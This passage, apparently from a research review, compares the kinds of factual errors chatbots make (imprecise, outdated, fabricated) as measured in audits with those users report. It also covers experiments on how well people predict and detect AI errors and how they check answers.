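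### Rumours, money and elections

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims already circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity had written about it. This test doesn't separate outdated answers from a model's own inventions, because the claims were never true and other people had made them up. But the errors that persisted suggest that publishing a correction isn't enough to keep a false claim out of chatbots' answers.

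The audit that comes closest to giving error shares is about personal finance. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a test by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models each of 121 questions five times and failed any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline. The 17 models still in service failed 57 percent of the time.

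| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | Imprecise |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | Imprecise |
| Stated an invented rule | 6.1% | Fabricated |
| Gave out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | Outdated |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | Unknown |

Saturn does separate outdated answers from invented ones, and it found nearly three invented rules for every outdated one. Both were rare compared with omissions. In 100 answers, about three or four would fail because of an invented rule and one because of old guidance. The large share of omissions is partly due to the marking, since an otherwise correct answer that omits one warning fails just like an answer with a made-up tax allowance. Randall doesn't mention whether the models could search the web. If they could not, the ratio of invented to outdated rules describes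 closed-book answers and belongs with the tests in the previous section. Saturn also benefits commercially if people distrust general chatbots.

Chatbots' answers about voting can become outdated because deadlines and procedures change between elections. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a continuing test of seven chatbots that a consultancy ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time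 in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the developer interface with the regular chatbot and found similar answers.

"Outdated or inaccurate" answers are again counted together in a single figure. In one published example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The dates could be from an earlier election or could never have applied to any election, and a voter who relied on them would miss the deadline either way.

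Other election audits produced different rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT's and Google's answers to voters were incomplete and inconsistent, although their accuracy was improving. It also found that the platforms directed voters to the official state website in less than half of nearly 1,000 answers. This is itself a weakness, because voters are most likely to find current election dates on the official site.

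### How search changes the mix of errors

When a chatbot searches the web, whether its answer is current depends less on when its training ended than on which page it finds, how old that page is and whether it follows the page. For the city in the first section, a chatbot that follows an old page could give the old census count of 318,500 instead of the current population of 347,200.

| What the search finds | Answer | Kind | What the user sees on opening the link |
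|---|---|---|---|
| The current estimate, which the model ignores | 318,500 | Outdated | The right figure |
| An old travel guide | 318,500 | Outdated | The same old figure |
| A page about the city and its suburbs | 612,000 | A true figure for a different area | The same figure, with a different definition |
| A census report without the figure | 352,900 | Misattributed, and perhaps fabricated | No such figure |

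The evidence indicates that search greatly reduces errors about recent events, since every chatbot in the Stanford test was far less accurate with search turned off. It also shows that misattributing claims to web pages, an error only chatbots that cite pages can make, is common in the products people use. It is unknown whether search makes fabricated answers rarer relative to outdated ones, because no audit here counts both kinds in the same chatbots with search on and off.

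Any such count would also depend on who chose the questions. The broadcasters took theirs from real searches but kept only those on which most of the broadcasters had published something. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports tests of six models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. ISD picked ten American states partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change. This is a sensible way to find outdated answers, but it makes them more common than they would be in an average state.

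The choice of questions can greatly change the share of answers with significant problems. Suppose users asked only two kinds of question, one with the World Cup question's rate of significant problems (9 percent) and one with the trade-war question's rate (48 percent). If half the questions were of each kind, 28.5 percent of answers would have a significant problem. If nine in ten were like the World Cup question, the figure would be 12.9 percent, with the same chatbots and journalists.

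## Comparing the errors users report with the errors measured

Surveys usually ask people which errors they have encountered, and seldom how common they think each kind is. To test whether users know how common each kind is, we therefore have to use the errors they report in place of their estimates. The table below compares those reports with the results of tests and audits. It adds one new source, *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), for which annotators labelled the errors of Fanar, a small Arabic model. They labelled each faulty passage separately because one answer could contain both a wrong name and an invented source.

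| Study and period | What it counts | Imprecise | Outdated | Fabricated | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users: Zhan and colleagues, by early 2024 | 404 mentions of a kind of error | 29% | 26% | 9% | 36% |
| Users: Kim, Lee and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chats | Reasons for dissatisfaction | 20% | Within a combined 16% | Within the same 16% | 64% |
| Users: Massenon and colleagues, 2022–24 | 350 app reviews | No category | No category | 15% | 85% |
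| Users: *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, autumn 2025 | 87 comments | 14%, including irrelevant answers | No category | Nearly 25% for false sources, plus invented facts | The rest |
| Models: Linardon, June 2025 | 99 faulty references | 65% | No category | 35% | None |
| Models: Saturn, 2026 | Failed financial answers | 55.5% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 36.1% |
| Models: Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 1,497 wrong answers about news | No category | 2%, probably too low | No category | 98% |
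| Models: *HalluTruthQA-4K*, 2026 | Faulty passages | No category | No category | 11% | 89% |

The broadcasters' audit is missing because it counts outdated and invented details together.

Only the survey by Zhan and colleagues and Saturn's test have a figure for all three kinds of error. If the last column is left out, 46 percent of the mentions in the survey are of imprecise answers, 40 percent of outdated ones and 14 percent of fabricated ones. In Saturn's test, 87 percent of the failures are imprecise, 4 percent outdated and 10 percent fabricated. Imprecise answers come first in both, and the figures for fabrication are fairly close, but the share of outdated answers is about ten times as high in the survey. Users may greatly overestimate how often chatbots are out of date, but the difference could also come from how the two studies counted, whom they asked and which chatbots they covered.

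### What the 404 mentions count

The 220 people in the survey ticked 404 boxes for kinds of error, an average of 1.8 each, leaving aside the few who chose "others". Of these ticks, 29 percent were for oversimplified answers, 26 percent for outdated, 22 percent for inaccurate, 15 percent for misleading and 9 percent for fabricated. These are shares of mentions, not of errors, because a user who had received forty oversimplified answers and one fabricated answer would have ticked each box once.

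Counting ticks therefore makes common and rare errors look more alike than they are. Suppose one kind of error affects 5 percent of answers and another affects 0.5 percent. A user who has read 100 answers has a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of having met the first kind at least once, and a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.995^100) of having met the second. The first kind is ten times as common but would get only about two and a half times as many ticks, even if users noticed every error.

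### The noticing filter

A formula shows how far reports can drift from the real error shares when some kinds of error are easier to notice than others. Let e_i be the error share of kind i, and d_i the probability that a user notices an error of that kind. With three kinds, the share of kind i among the errors users report is:

r_i = (e_i × d_i) / (e_1 × d_1 + e_2 × d_2 + e_3 × d_3)

The table applies this to 100 wrong answers, using invented numbers. The casual user notices 60 percent of imprecise answers, 50 percent of outdated ones and 10 percent of fabricated ones. The careful user notices the same percentages of imprecise and outdated answers, but looks up every source and so notices 90 percent of fabricated ones.

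| Kind | Wrong answers | Casual user notices | Share of casual user's reports | Careful user notices | Share of careful user's reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | 30 | 18 | 55% | 18 | 25% |
| Outdated | 20 | 10 | 30% | 10 | 14% |
| Fabricated | 50 | 5 | 15% | 45 | 62% |

Half of the wrong answers are fabricated, but the casual user complains about fabrication least often. The careful user received the same answers and complains mostly about fabrication. False sources may similarly top the students' list because they are easy to check.

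Dividing each share of reports by its noticing rate recovers the original mix of errors. For the casual user, 55 / 0.6, 30 / 0.5 and 15 / 0.1 are in the ratio 30 to 20 to 50, apart from rounding. Without the rates, the reports fit almost any set of error shares. For Saturn's ratio of outdated to invented rules to produce the survey's ratio of outdated to fabricated mentions, users would have to notice outdated answers nearly eight times as readily as fabricated ones. The difference in the hypothetical example is only fivefold, so differences in noticing alone may not explain the gap.

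Reports can also be misclassified, as when Zhan and colleagues counted made-up current events as outdated information. If two of the casual user's fabrication reports were misclassified this way, outdated answers would rise from 30 to 36 percent of the user's reports and fabrication would fall from 15 to 9 percent.

Surveys suggest that the filter also operates outside invented examples. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that one in nine people who use AI daily to find facts say they have "never" encountered a hallucination. If 1 percent of answers were wrong, only about 3 percent of people who asked one question a day for a year would receive no wrong answer. Some of those who said "never" may have started recently or ask only easy questions, but others have probably believed a false answer. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 18 percent of respondents said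 they had not experienced hallucinations and 14 percent were unsure. One unsure respondent had noticed none but couldn't rule out being affected.

Researchers can also look for fabricated citations that authors, reviewers and editors missed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searches four large collections of scientific papers for citations that match no known publication. Typing errors and gaps in the indexes produced such citations before language models existed, so the study uses the earlier rate as a baseline and attributes the increase since then to chatbots. It can't show what share of fabricated citations authors notice, because the ones they found and deleted don't appear in the papers.

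Nonsense is probably the easiest error to notice. It makes up 25 percent of the hallucination reports in app reviews, compared with 15 percent for fabrication. Among Fanar's labelled errors, nonsensical or irrelevant passages make up 1.5 percent and fabrication 11.1 percent. If the apps had made errors in Fanar's proportions, reviewers would have had to report nonsense about twelve times as readily as fabrication. But the apps were older and many of them generated images, so some of the difference must come from the apps producing a larger share of nonsense. In the Reddit discussions, complaints about reliability far outnumber those about privacy or bias. Li and colleagues explain this similarly, saying that users see a failed answer at once but may not notice other harms.

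### What the question asks for

Oversimplification ranked first when Zhan and colleagues asked about "deceptive" answers, but false sources ranked first when the students had to describe cases of "hallucination". The wording of the questions probably explains some of this difference. A true but oversimplified answer can deceive by leaving something out, so it fits the first question. About half of American adults know that "hallucination" means making things up, so the second question encourages reports of made-up information. Li and colleagues classified 3.95 percent of all risks reported on Reddit, where the word is common, as hallucinations, 2.94 percent as misinformation and 1.56 percent as factual inaccuracy. However, a user who writes that a chatbot "hallucinated" may mean any false answer, and a classifier has little information beyond the word.

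Reports of outdated information may depend more on whether a survey lists it as an option than on whether the survey uses the word "hallucination". Nearly half of Zhan and colleagues' respondents chose "outdated information" from a list, but it formed no group among the students' freely written comments. *39% of Americans Verify AI-generated Information Using Google or Other Sources* (2025), from the chatbot company ChatOn, reports that 36 percent of respondents sometimes encounter outdated information and 19 percent made-up sources, though the company's press release calls all of these problems "AI hallucinations". The release doesn't state the sample size or the exact questions, so this is weak evidence, but outdated answers were reported more often than inventions in both surveys that listed the two separately. People may not think of an old fact as a hallucination, or as worth mentioning,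 until they see it on a list.

A fair test of how wording affects users' reports would randomly assign users to be asked about "deceptive" answers, "hallucinations" or "wrong answers", and give them all the same response options. Comparing the existing studies can't isolate the effect of wording because they differ in too many other ways, including their respondents' expertise and the years they cover.

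Researchers' categories are just as unsettled. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, reviews studies of hallucination and finds five recurring types: false statements, irrelevant answers, contradictions, confusion about time and breaches of ethical norms. This list covers outdated answers but has no specific category for inventions, while the app-review study has a category for inventions but none specifically for outdated answers. *LAAF* does not pool the frequencies because the studies' definitions, prompts and subjects are incompatible. Averaging the columns of the table at the start of this section would be meaningless for the same reason.

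### Different chatbots and different questions

Most of the user reports describe older chatbots than the ones tested. The high share of outdated answers in the survey may therefore have been accurate at the time, and people who still expect that share may be basing it on a chatbot that has since been replaced. Web search also makes the reports harder to compare with the tests, because few people remember whether the chatbot had searched.

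Even with the same models, the error rate depends heavily on the subject. *GhostCite* (2026) had 13 models produce references in 40 fields of computer science and checked whether they were valid. The share of invalid references was 80 percent for digital libraries and 47 percent for research on sound. Librarians and audio engineers could therefore give quite different accounts of the same chatbot in surveys, and both groups could be accurate.

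Testers also choose questions with answers they can check. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* lists some from the broadcasters' audit, such as how Donald Trump calculated tariffs and why Justin Trudeau resigned. People also use chatbots for tasks other than answering factual questions. In ChatOn's survey, 74 percent of respondents used them to find information, 65 percent to write emails and messages, and 54 percent to come up with ideas. Someone who asks for a lecture outline and gets three bland headings can reasonably complain of oversimplification, but a test of factual questions would not record that problem.

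### Two sets of labels for the same answers

Most of these obstacles would disappear if users and experts labelled the same answers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and described what was wrong with a chatbot's answers. A developer specialising in language models then labelled the same answers separately. Together they used 49 different labels. Both sides used 20 of these, only the scientists used another 15, and only the developer used the other 14.

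One answer described the first tests of a set of microphones. The developer noted missing detail. The scientist who had worked on it also saw that the answer had left out the main test, which came earlier and had taught the team most of its lessons, and so called it an error of chronology. Both descriptions are fair, but they would put the answer in different columns of a table. (The counts concern the labels in use, so they don't show how often the two sides agreed about an answer.)

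Ten other scientists then judged answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a checklist of errors. Before seeing the checklist, eight complained of missing detail, but only one noticed fabricated details in a citation, after seeing their own name given wrongly. According to the results table, eight more reported such details with the checklist, although the text names only five people. If the table is right, nine of the ten had received fabricated citation details and only one had noticed them unaided. We would expect this pattern from the filter, and it appeared even though these readers knew the papers well.

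The study's error shares can't be applied to ordinary chatbots. The study used Mixtral, a small and now old model, and had it answer from passages in the papers, which made outdated answers unlikely. The participants on both sides were experts, not ordinary users.

### What can be concluded about shares

The evidence doesn't establish whether users' expectations match the actual share of each kind of error. Fabrication is a small part of what people report in the one survey that covers all three kinds, and a small part of Saturn's failures too. This agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the survey counted memories of an early ChatGPT on any subject, while Saturn counted failed answers about money. The small number of complaints doesn't show that fabrication is rare, because fabricated answers are the ones a casual reader is least likely to catch.

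Users' beliefs are better supported for imprecise answers. These are the most common error in the survey, in Saturn's test and among Linardon's faulty references, so users are probably right to expect many answers that are roughly correct but incomplete or slightly off. Their share depends on how strictly answers are judged.

The rate of outdated answers is the least certain. Five of the eight studies in the table have no separate figure for it, and the figures in the other three range from 2 to 26 percent, so it would be hard to show that a user's estimate in that range is wrong.

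Kim, Lee and colleagues had users go through their own chats and mark the unsatisfactory answers, which is half of the study that would settle the question. For the other half, specialists would need to check those answers against sources and label each error, then do the same for a sample of the unmarked answers. The unmarked answers are essential because they contain the errors that users missed.

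## Experiments on whether people can predict and recognise errors

In an experiment, researchers know which answers are wrong, so they can count the errors that participants miss. Some experiments show participants how an AI handled a few questions and ask them to predict how it will do on others. Other experiments ask participants to read an answer and judge whether it is right. Most experiments measure only whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, and very few examine whether people can identify the kind of error.

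### Learning where an AI fails

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues write a user's mental model of an AI as a function, m: x → {T, F}. For each input x, the user either trusts the AI to get it right (T) or does not (F). A perfect mental model would separate T from F at the error boundary, the line between the inputs the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Real users have to learn this boundary from a limited number of interactions. A longer version of the paper showed that such mental models can greatly improve the results people achieve with an AI.

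A simple error boundary should be easier to learn. "It has no information about events after June" is a rule with one condition, while "it is wrong about small cities unless it searches and finds a recent page" has three. Consistent errors should also be easier to learn. If a chatbot always fails on a certain kind of question, a user will see the failure in one or two attempts. If it fails 30 percent of the time, a user who tries three such questions has a 34 percent chance of seeing no failure (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

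By this reasoning, outdated answers would be the easiest errors to predict if a single cutoff date applied to every answer, but the effective cutoff differs between subjects, and web search changes it again. Fabrication is less consistent. In Linardon's test of GPT-4o, 6 percent of the references on depression were fabricated, compared with 29 percent of those on body dysmorphic disorder. A student who looked up five of the references on depression would have had about a 73 percent chance of finding that all five existed, and could then reasonably trust the references on body dysmorphic disorder too.

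The boundary also moves whenever a developer updates the AI, a problem Bansal and colleagues set out to solve. A new version can make fewer errors overall but still fail on questions where users had learned to trust the old one.

### From one answer to the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a single answer. They write b(x|f) for a person's estimate of the probability that model f will answer question x correctly. The person then sees the model's answer to a different question, x′, and may revise the estimate to b(x|x′, f). The change in belief is:

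Δ = b(x|x′, f) − b(x|f)

If someone gives a chatbot a 60 percent chance of solving an arithmetic problem, then raises the estimate to 75 percent after seeing it answer an economics question correctly, the change in the estimate (Δ) is 15 percentage points. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which a person revises an estimate after seeing an answer.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples through an online survey in which each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests and covered subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs likely to change them. The data therefore contain more changes of mind than a random sample would.

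These changes were fairly predictable. The best predictor was BERT, a small, older language model, which the researchers trained on the text of the questions and on whether the first answer was right. They tested it on 492 new pairs and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a pair that changed people's estimates than to one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

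| What the program knew | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
| The same, and whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| The same as in the first row, and the text of both questions (BERT) | 0.81 |

People evidently generalise in similar ways and take the content of the questions into account. But the AUC concerns only whether they change their estimate, and a predictable change can still be a mistake.

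BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates more often than a right one (46 percent of the time compared with 32 percent). One published example pairs a basic question about colour with a complex one about chemistry. If a model gets the colour question right, people learn little about whether it can answer the chemistry question, but if it gets the colour question wrong, they are more likely to doubt that it can.

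### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly, but the weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who recognises the weaker model's limits gives it only arithmetic, while a user who has seen the stronger model do advanced calculus gives it every type of question. The table is based on ten questions of each type, with a gain of 1 for each right answer and a loss of c for each wrong one.

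| Model | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stronger | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 − 10c |

The stronger model is worth more as long as c is below 1. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the stronger model is worth −10, and the user would be better off with the weaker one. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two models if one answers everything the other does and neither is always right or always wrong. But they prove only that some choice of questions favours the weaker model, and people may not choose questions that way.

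The researchers scored eight real models on how well people's beliefs would match the models' answers. A belief b scores b points if the answer is right and α(1 − b) points if it is wrong, and the total is rescaled to between 0 and 1. A larger α gives more weight to mistakes. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b reaches α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99.

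| Belief at which the user relies on the model | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious user and worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This is plausible, since people who see a model answer more questions correctly have more reason to trust it, and they then also trust it on questions it gets wrong.

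But the reversal is very small. At the 99 percent threshold, wrong answers get almost all the weight, so the score is close to people's average predicted doubt (1 − b) about those answers. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would think a wrong answer from either GPT-4 or Alpaca had a little over a 60 percent chance of being right. Each score is based on 500 sampled pairs, so a difference of 0.013 could be due to chance. The beliefs were also predicted by BERT, not collected from people who had used these models.

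### A hard success and an easy failure

One published example begins with an economics question. People have a disposable income of $10,000, spend $8,000 of it and save $10 of every additional $100. The question asks for the marginal propensity to consume, meaning the share of additional income that people spend. The answer is 0.9, because they spend $90 of each additional $100. (The tempting wrong answer is 0.8, the share they spend of their whole income.) Respondents who saw a model get this right became more confident that it could also solve this problem:

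((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)) = ?

The first inner bracket is 8 − 5 = 3 and the second is 1 − 7 = −6, so the answer is −3. Meta's Llama-2 answered the economics question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

The respondents' inference would have been sound about a person, since people learn to add and multiply before they study economics. Language models don't learn skills in that order. Llama-2 had probably been trained on many explanations of the marginal propensity to consume, but never on that particular string of numbers.

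*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar tendency to judge an AI by human standards. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment tested predictions of choices rather than of factual errors, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

The same inference can lead users to miss an outdated answer. A chatbot may correctly explain how statisticians adjust a census for people it missed, which most users would find difficult, and then give the old count of 318,500 as a city's current population. A user who judges by difficulty would trust the second answer because of the first. How recently each fact could have changed is a better guide, because the population changes constantly while the method has changed little for years.

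Current models are far better at mathematics than Llama-2, so this particular failure no longer occurs, but the tendency behind the inference may persist. The survey asked about hypothetical, unnamed models, so respondents were not reacting to Llama-2's reputation. However, Vafa and colleagues expect that people may generalise differently as they come to understand language models better, and their data are more than two years old.

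### Learning from repeated errors

A single answer is weak evidence, and people usually see many. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

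| Failures in ten attempts | Success rate participants saw | Average bid | Success rate the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

The last column assumes that people bid what they expected to win on average. On that assumption, their expectations fell by only 12 points across the groups, while the tool's success rate fell by 40. The low bids may partly reflect caution about losing money. Participants also had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have doubted their prompts as well as the tool.

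Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if it is clear enough. The pattern was quite clear in this experiment because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and all the failures were at one end. Participants could also see at a glance that a diagram was wrong. When a chatbot invents one reference in five, its users have no such clear pattern to go by and can't spot the false references at a glance.

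People also carry their expectations from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. For each additional 10 percentage points in people's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

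Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, prescribes. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80 to 60 percent, they would lower it to about 70. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, so these results describe people's habits and do not depend on the quality of a particular model.

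Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system that does one task well is often good at others, so some carry-over of confidence is reasonable. Carry-over becomes a problem when the tasks involve different kinds of error. Grammar rules hardly change, so someone who has used a chatbot to correct letters for a year has had little chance to see an outdated answer. They may still bring the confidence they gained from those letters to a question about this month's train times.

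### Subtle and obvious falsehoods

In the experiments described so far, participants could see which answers were right, but chatbot users usually have to judge from the text. For *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 questions: a genuine one, a subtly fabricated one and an obviously fabricated one. One question asked what colour the sun is from space. The genuine answer was white, the subtly fabricated one was pale violet, and the obviously fabricated one was neon green, supposedly a secret of the world's space agencies.

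Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers, six of each type, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Answer | Average rating without warning | With warning | Correctly judged without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
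| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | 72% across both groups | 72% across both groups |
| Slightly altered | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Grossly altered | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Without a warning, people missed three in four of the subtle falsehoods and about half of the obvious ones. Many were probably unsure rather than convinced, since 3.29 is close to the middle of the scale. The warning improved detection by 6 to 9 points and did not make people doubt the genuine answers. But it helped least with the subtle falsehoods, where people needed help most, and it had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared false answers.

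The warning may work less well in everyday use. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, so participants who took the warning seriously soon found reasons to keep doing so. Someone who sees the same warning under hundreds of good answers could easily stop reading it.

Both altered versions are fabrications, although one at first resembles an imprecise answer. A violet sun is as invented as a green one, and the two differ mainly in how obvious the falsehood is. The experiment supports the idea of a noticing filter, because people missed the plausible falsehoods more often, but it doesn't show whether they can distinguish a rough answer from an invented one.

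The same design could test that with different answers. Participants would see a city's population given as "about 300,000", 318,500 or 352,900, say what, if anything, they thought was wrong, and choose one thing to check. The choice of check matters because someone may correctly suspect 318,500 but look for a typing error instead of a newer figure.

GPT-3.5 wrote these falsehoods on request for a game, so the detection rates don't apply to errors that it or any newer model makes unprompted. Newer models can probably write more convincing falsehoods. The finding that people miss subtle fabrications more often than absurd ones is less likely to depend on the model.

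### What people can tell from an explanation

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers partly indicate whether its answer is right, but the chat window normally doesn't show them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who saw only the question and the model's explanation. The researchers' university announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

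Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability that each of 40 answers was right. They then measured the gaps between people and the models in calibration and discrimination. They measured discrimination by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's confidence |
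|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

The overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. A person used to easier questions could reasonably expect a higher rate. That expectation does not explain the discrimination result as well, because someone who expects too many right answers can still rate the right ones higher than the wrong ones.

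Participants also had trouble improving on the model's answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right 39 percent of the time. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects and no source to consult, so doubting the model helped them little.

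A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some participants' answers came with no reasoning at all, just a statement of about nine words giving the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident after the bare statement. The extra text did not help them find the errors. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference too small to matter. (Wording matched to the model's own probabilities did narrow both gaps.)

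A paragraph about migration and new housing would make the old figure of 318,500 for the city's population more convincing, but the figure would still be out of date. Even an explanation that is accurate in every detail could accompany a number from ten years ago.

All three models are old, and explanations from newer models may reveal more or less about their errors. The effect of length probably applies more widely. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people gave ChatGPT's numerical advice more weight when it included an explanation, but less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor.

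The conversational format also seems to make information more believable. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, participants found information from voice and text agents more credible than information from a static online encyclopedia, and they were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information when it came from the agents. Yet they rated the encyclopedia the most trustworthy application overall. People who tell pollsters they distrust chatbots may therefore still believe a particular answer.

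### Naming what is wrong

Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues included outdated answers as a separate kind of error or asked participants to name the error in each answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Three evaluators from the research team judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. In the first two rounds, their forms had separate questions about correctness, depth, whether the information was up to date, and other qualities. Two analysts then compared the evaluators' scores with their comments.

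The evaluators often gave a reason that applied to a different question. They confused correctness with depth in the first round and with being up to date in the second. The second confusion is understandable, since an outdated answer is also incorrect today.

One answer from Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, shows why the distinction matters. Le Chat said that no law forbids AI in public schools and mentioned a Portuguese measure. The three evaluators gave the answer the same score for different reasons: one thought the information was out of date, another thought the answer was incomplete, and the third thought it was off topic. A user with the first view would look for a newer source, one with the second would ask for more detail, and one with the third would rephrase the question.

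The evaluators also missed problems. In the third round, the researchers asked about things that do not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. Oliveira and colleagues consider this list speculation, but none of the evaluators objected to it. The oversight is more excusable than the researchers suggest, because Gemini had first corrected the false premise.

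The evaluators also missed a problem with timing. Le Chat was asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, and the dates were then moved to mid-May. It still suggested three blossom festivals, and mentioned only at the end that the trees would usually have finished flowering by then. The evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information. Like the participants in the experiment on explanations, they tended to reward long answers.

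The study had three evaluators, too few to show how common these mistakes are. They were also academics who knew the study's purpose, so ordinary users might do worse. But ordinary users would not have to apply a long list of overlapping criteria, and the forms may have caused some of the confusion.

### How people check

In October 2026, the consultancy Analysis Group (2026) announced an article in *Current Opinion in Psychology* by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey on how consumers deal with false answers from AI advisers. The article reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. O'Laughlin and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting other sources) and reliance (using the answer in a decision), which they say researchers often conflate. For instance, the warning in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues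 increased scepticism, but the researchers did not measure whether it led participants to consult other sources.

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) studied verification by watching 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. Each participant worked for half an hour while thinking aloud and was interviewed afterwards. Participants did not know beforehand that the study was about verification.

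Participants usually checked an answer when something in it clashed with what they already knew. They could also become suspicious of a bold claim without a reference, wording that did not sound like the original paper, or a long source list when the answer used only a few of the sources. These triggers work better for people who know the subject. One participant admitted accepting plausible-sounding information when working on a less familiar topic.

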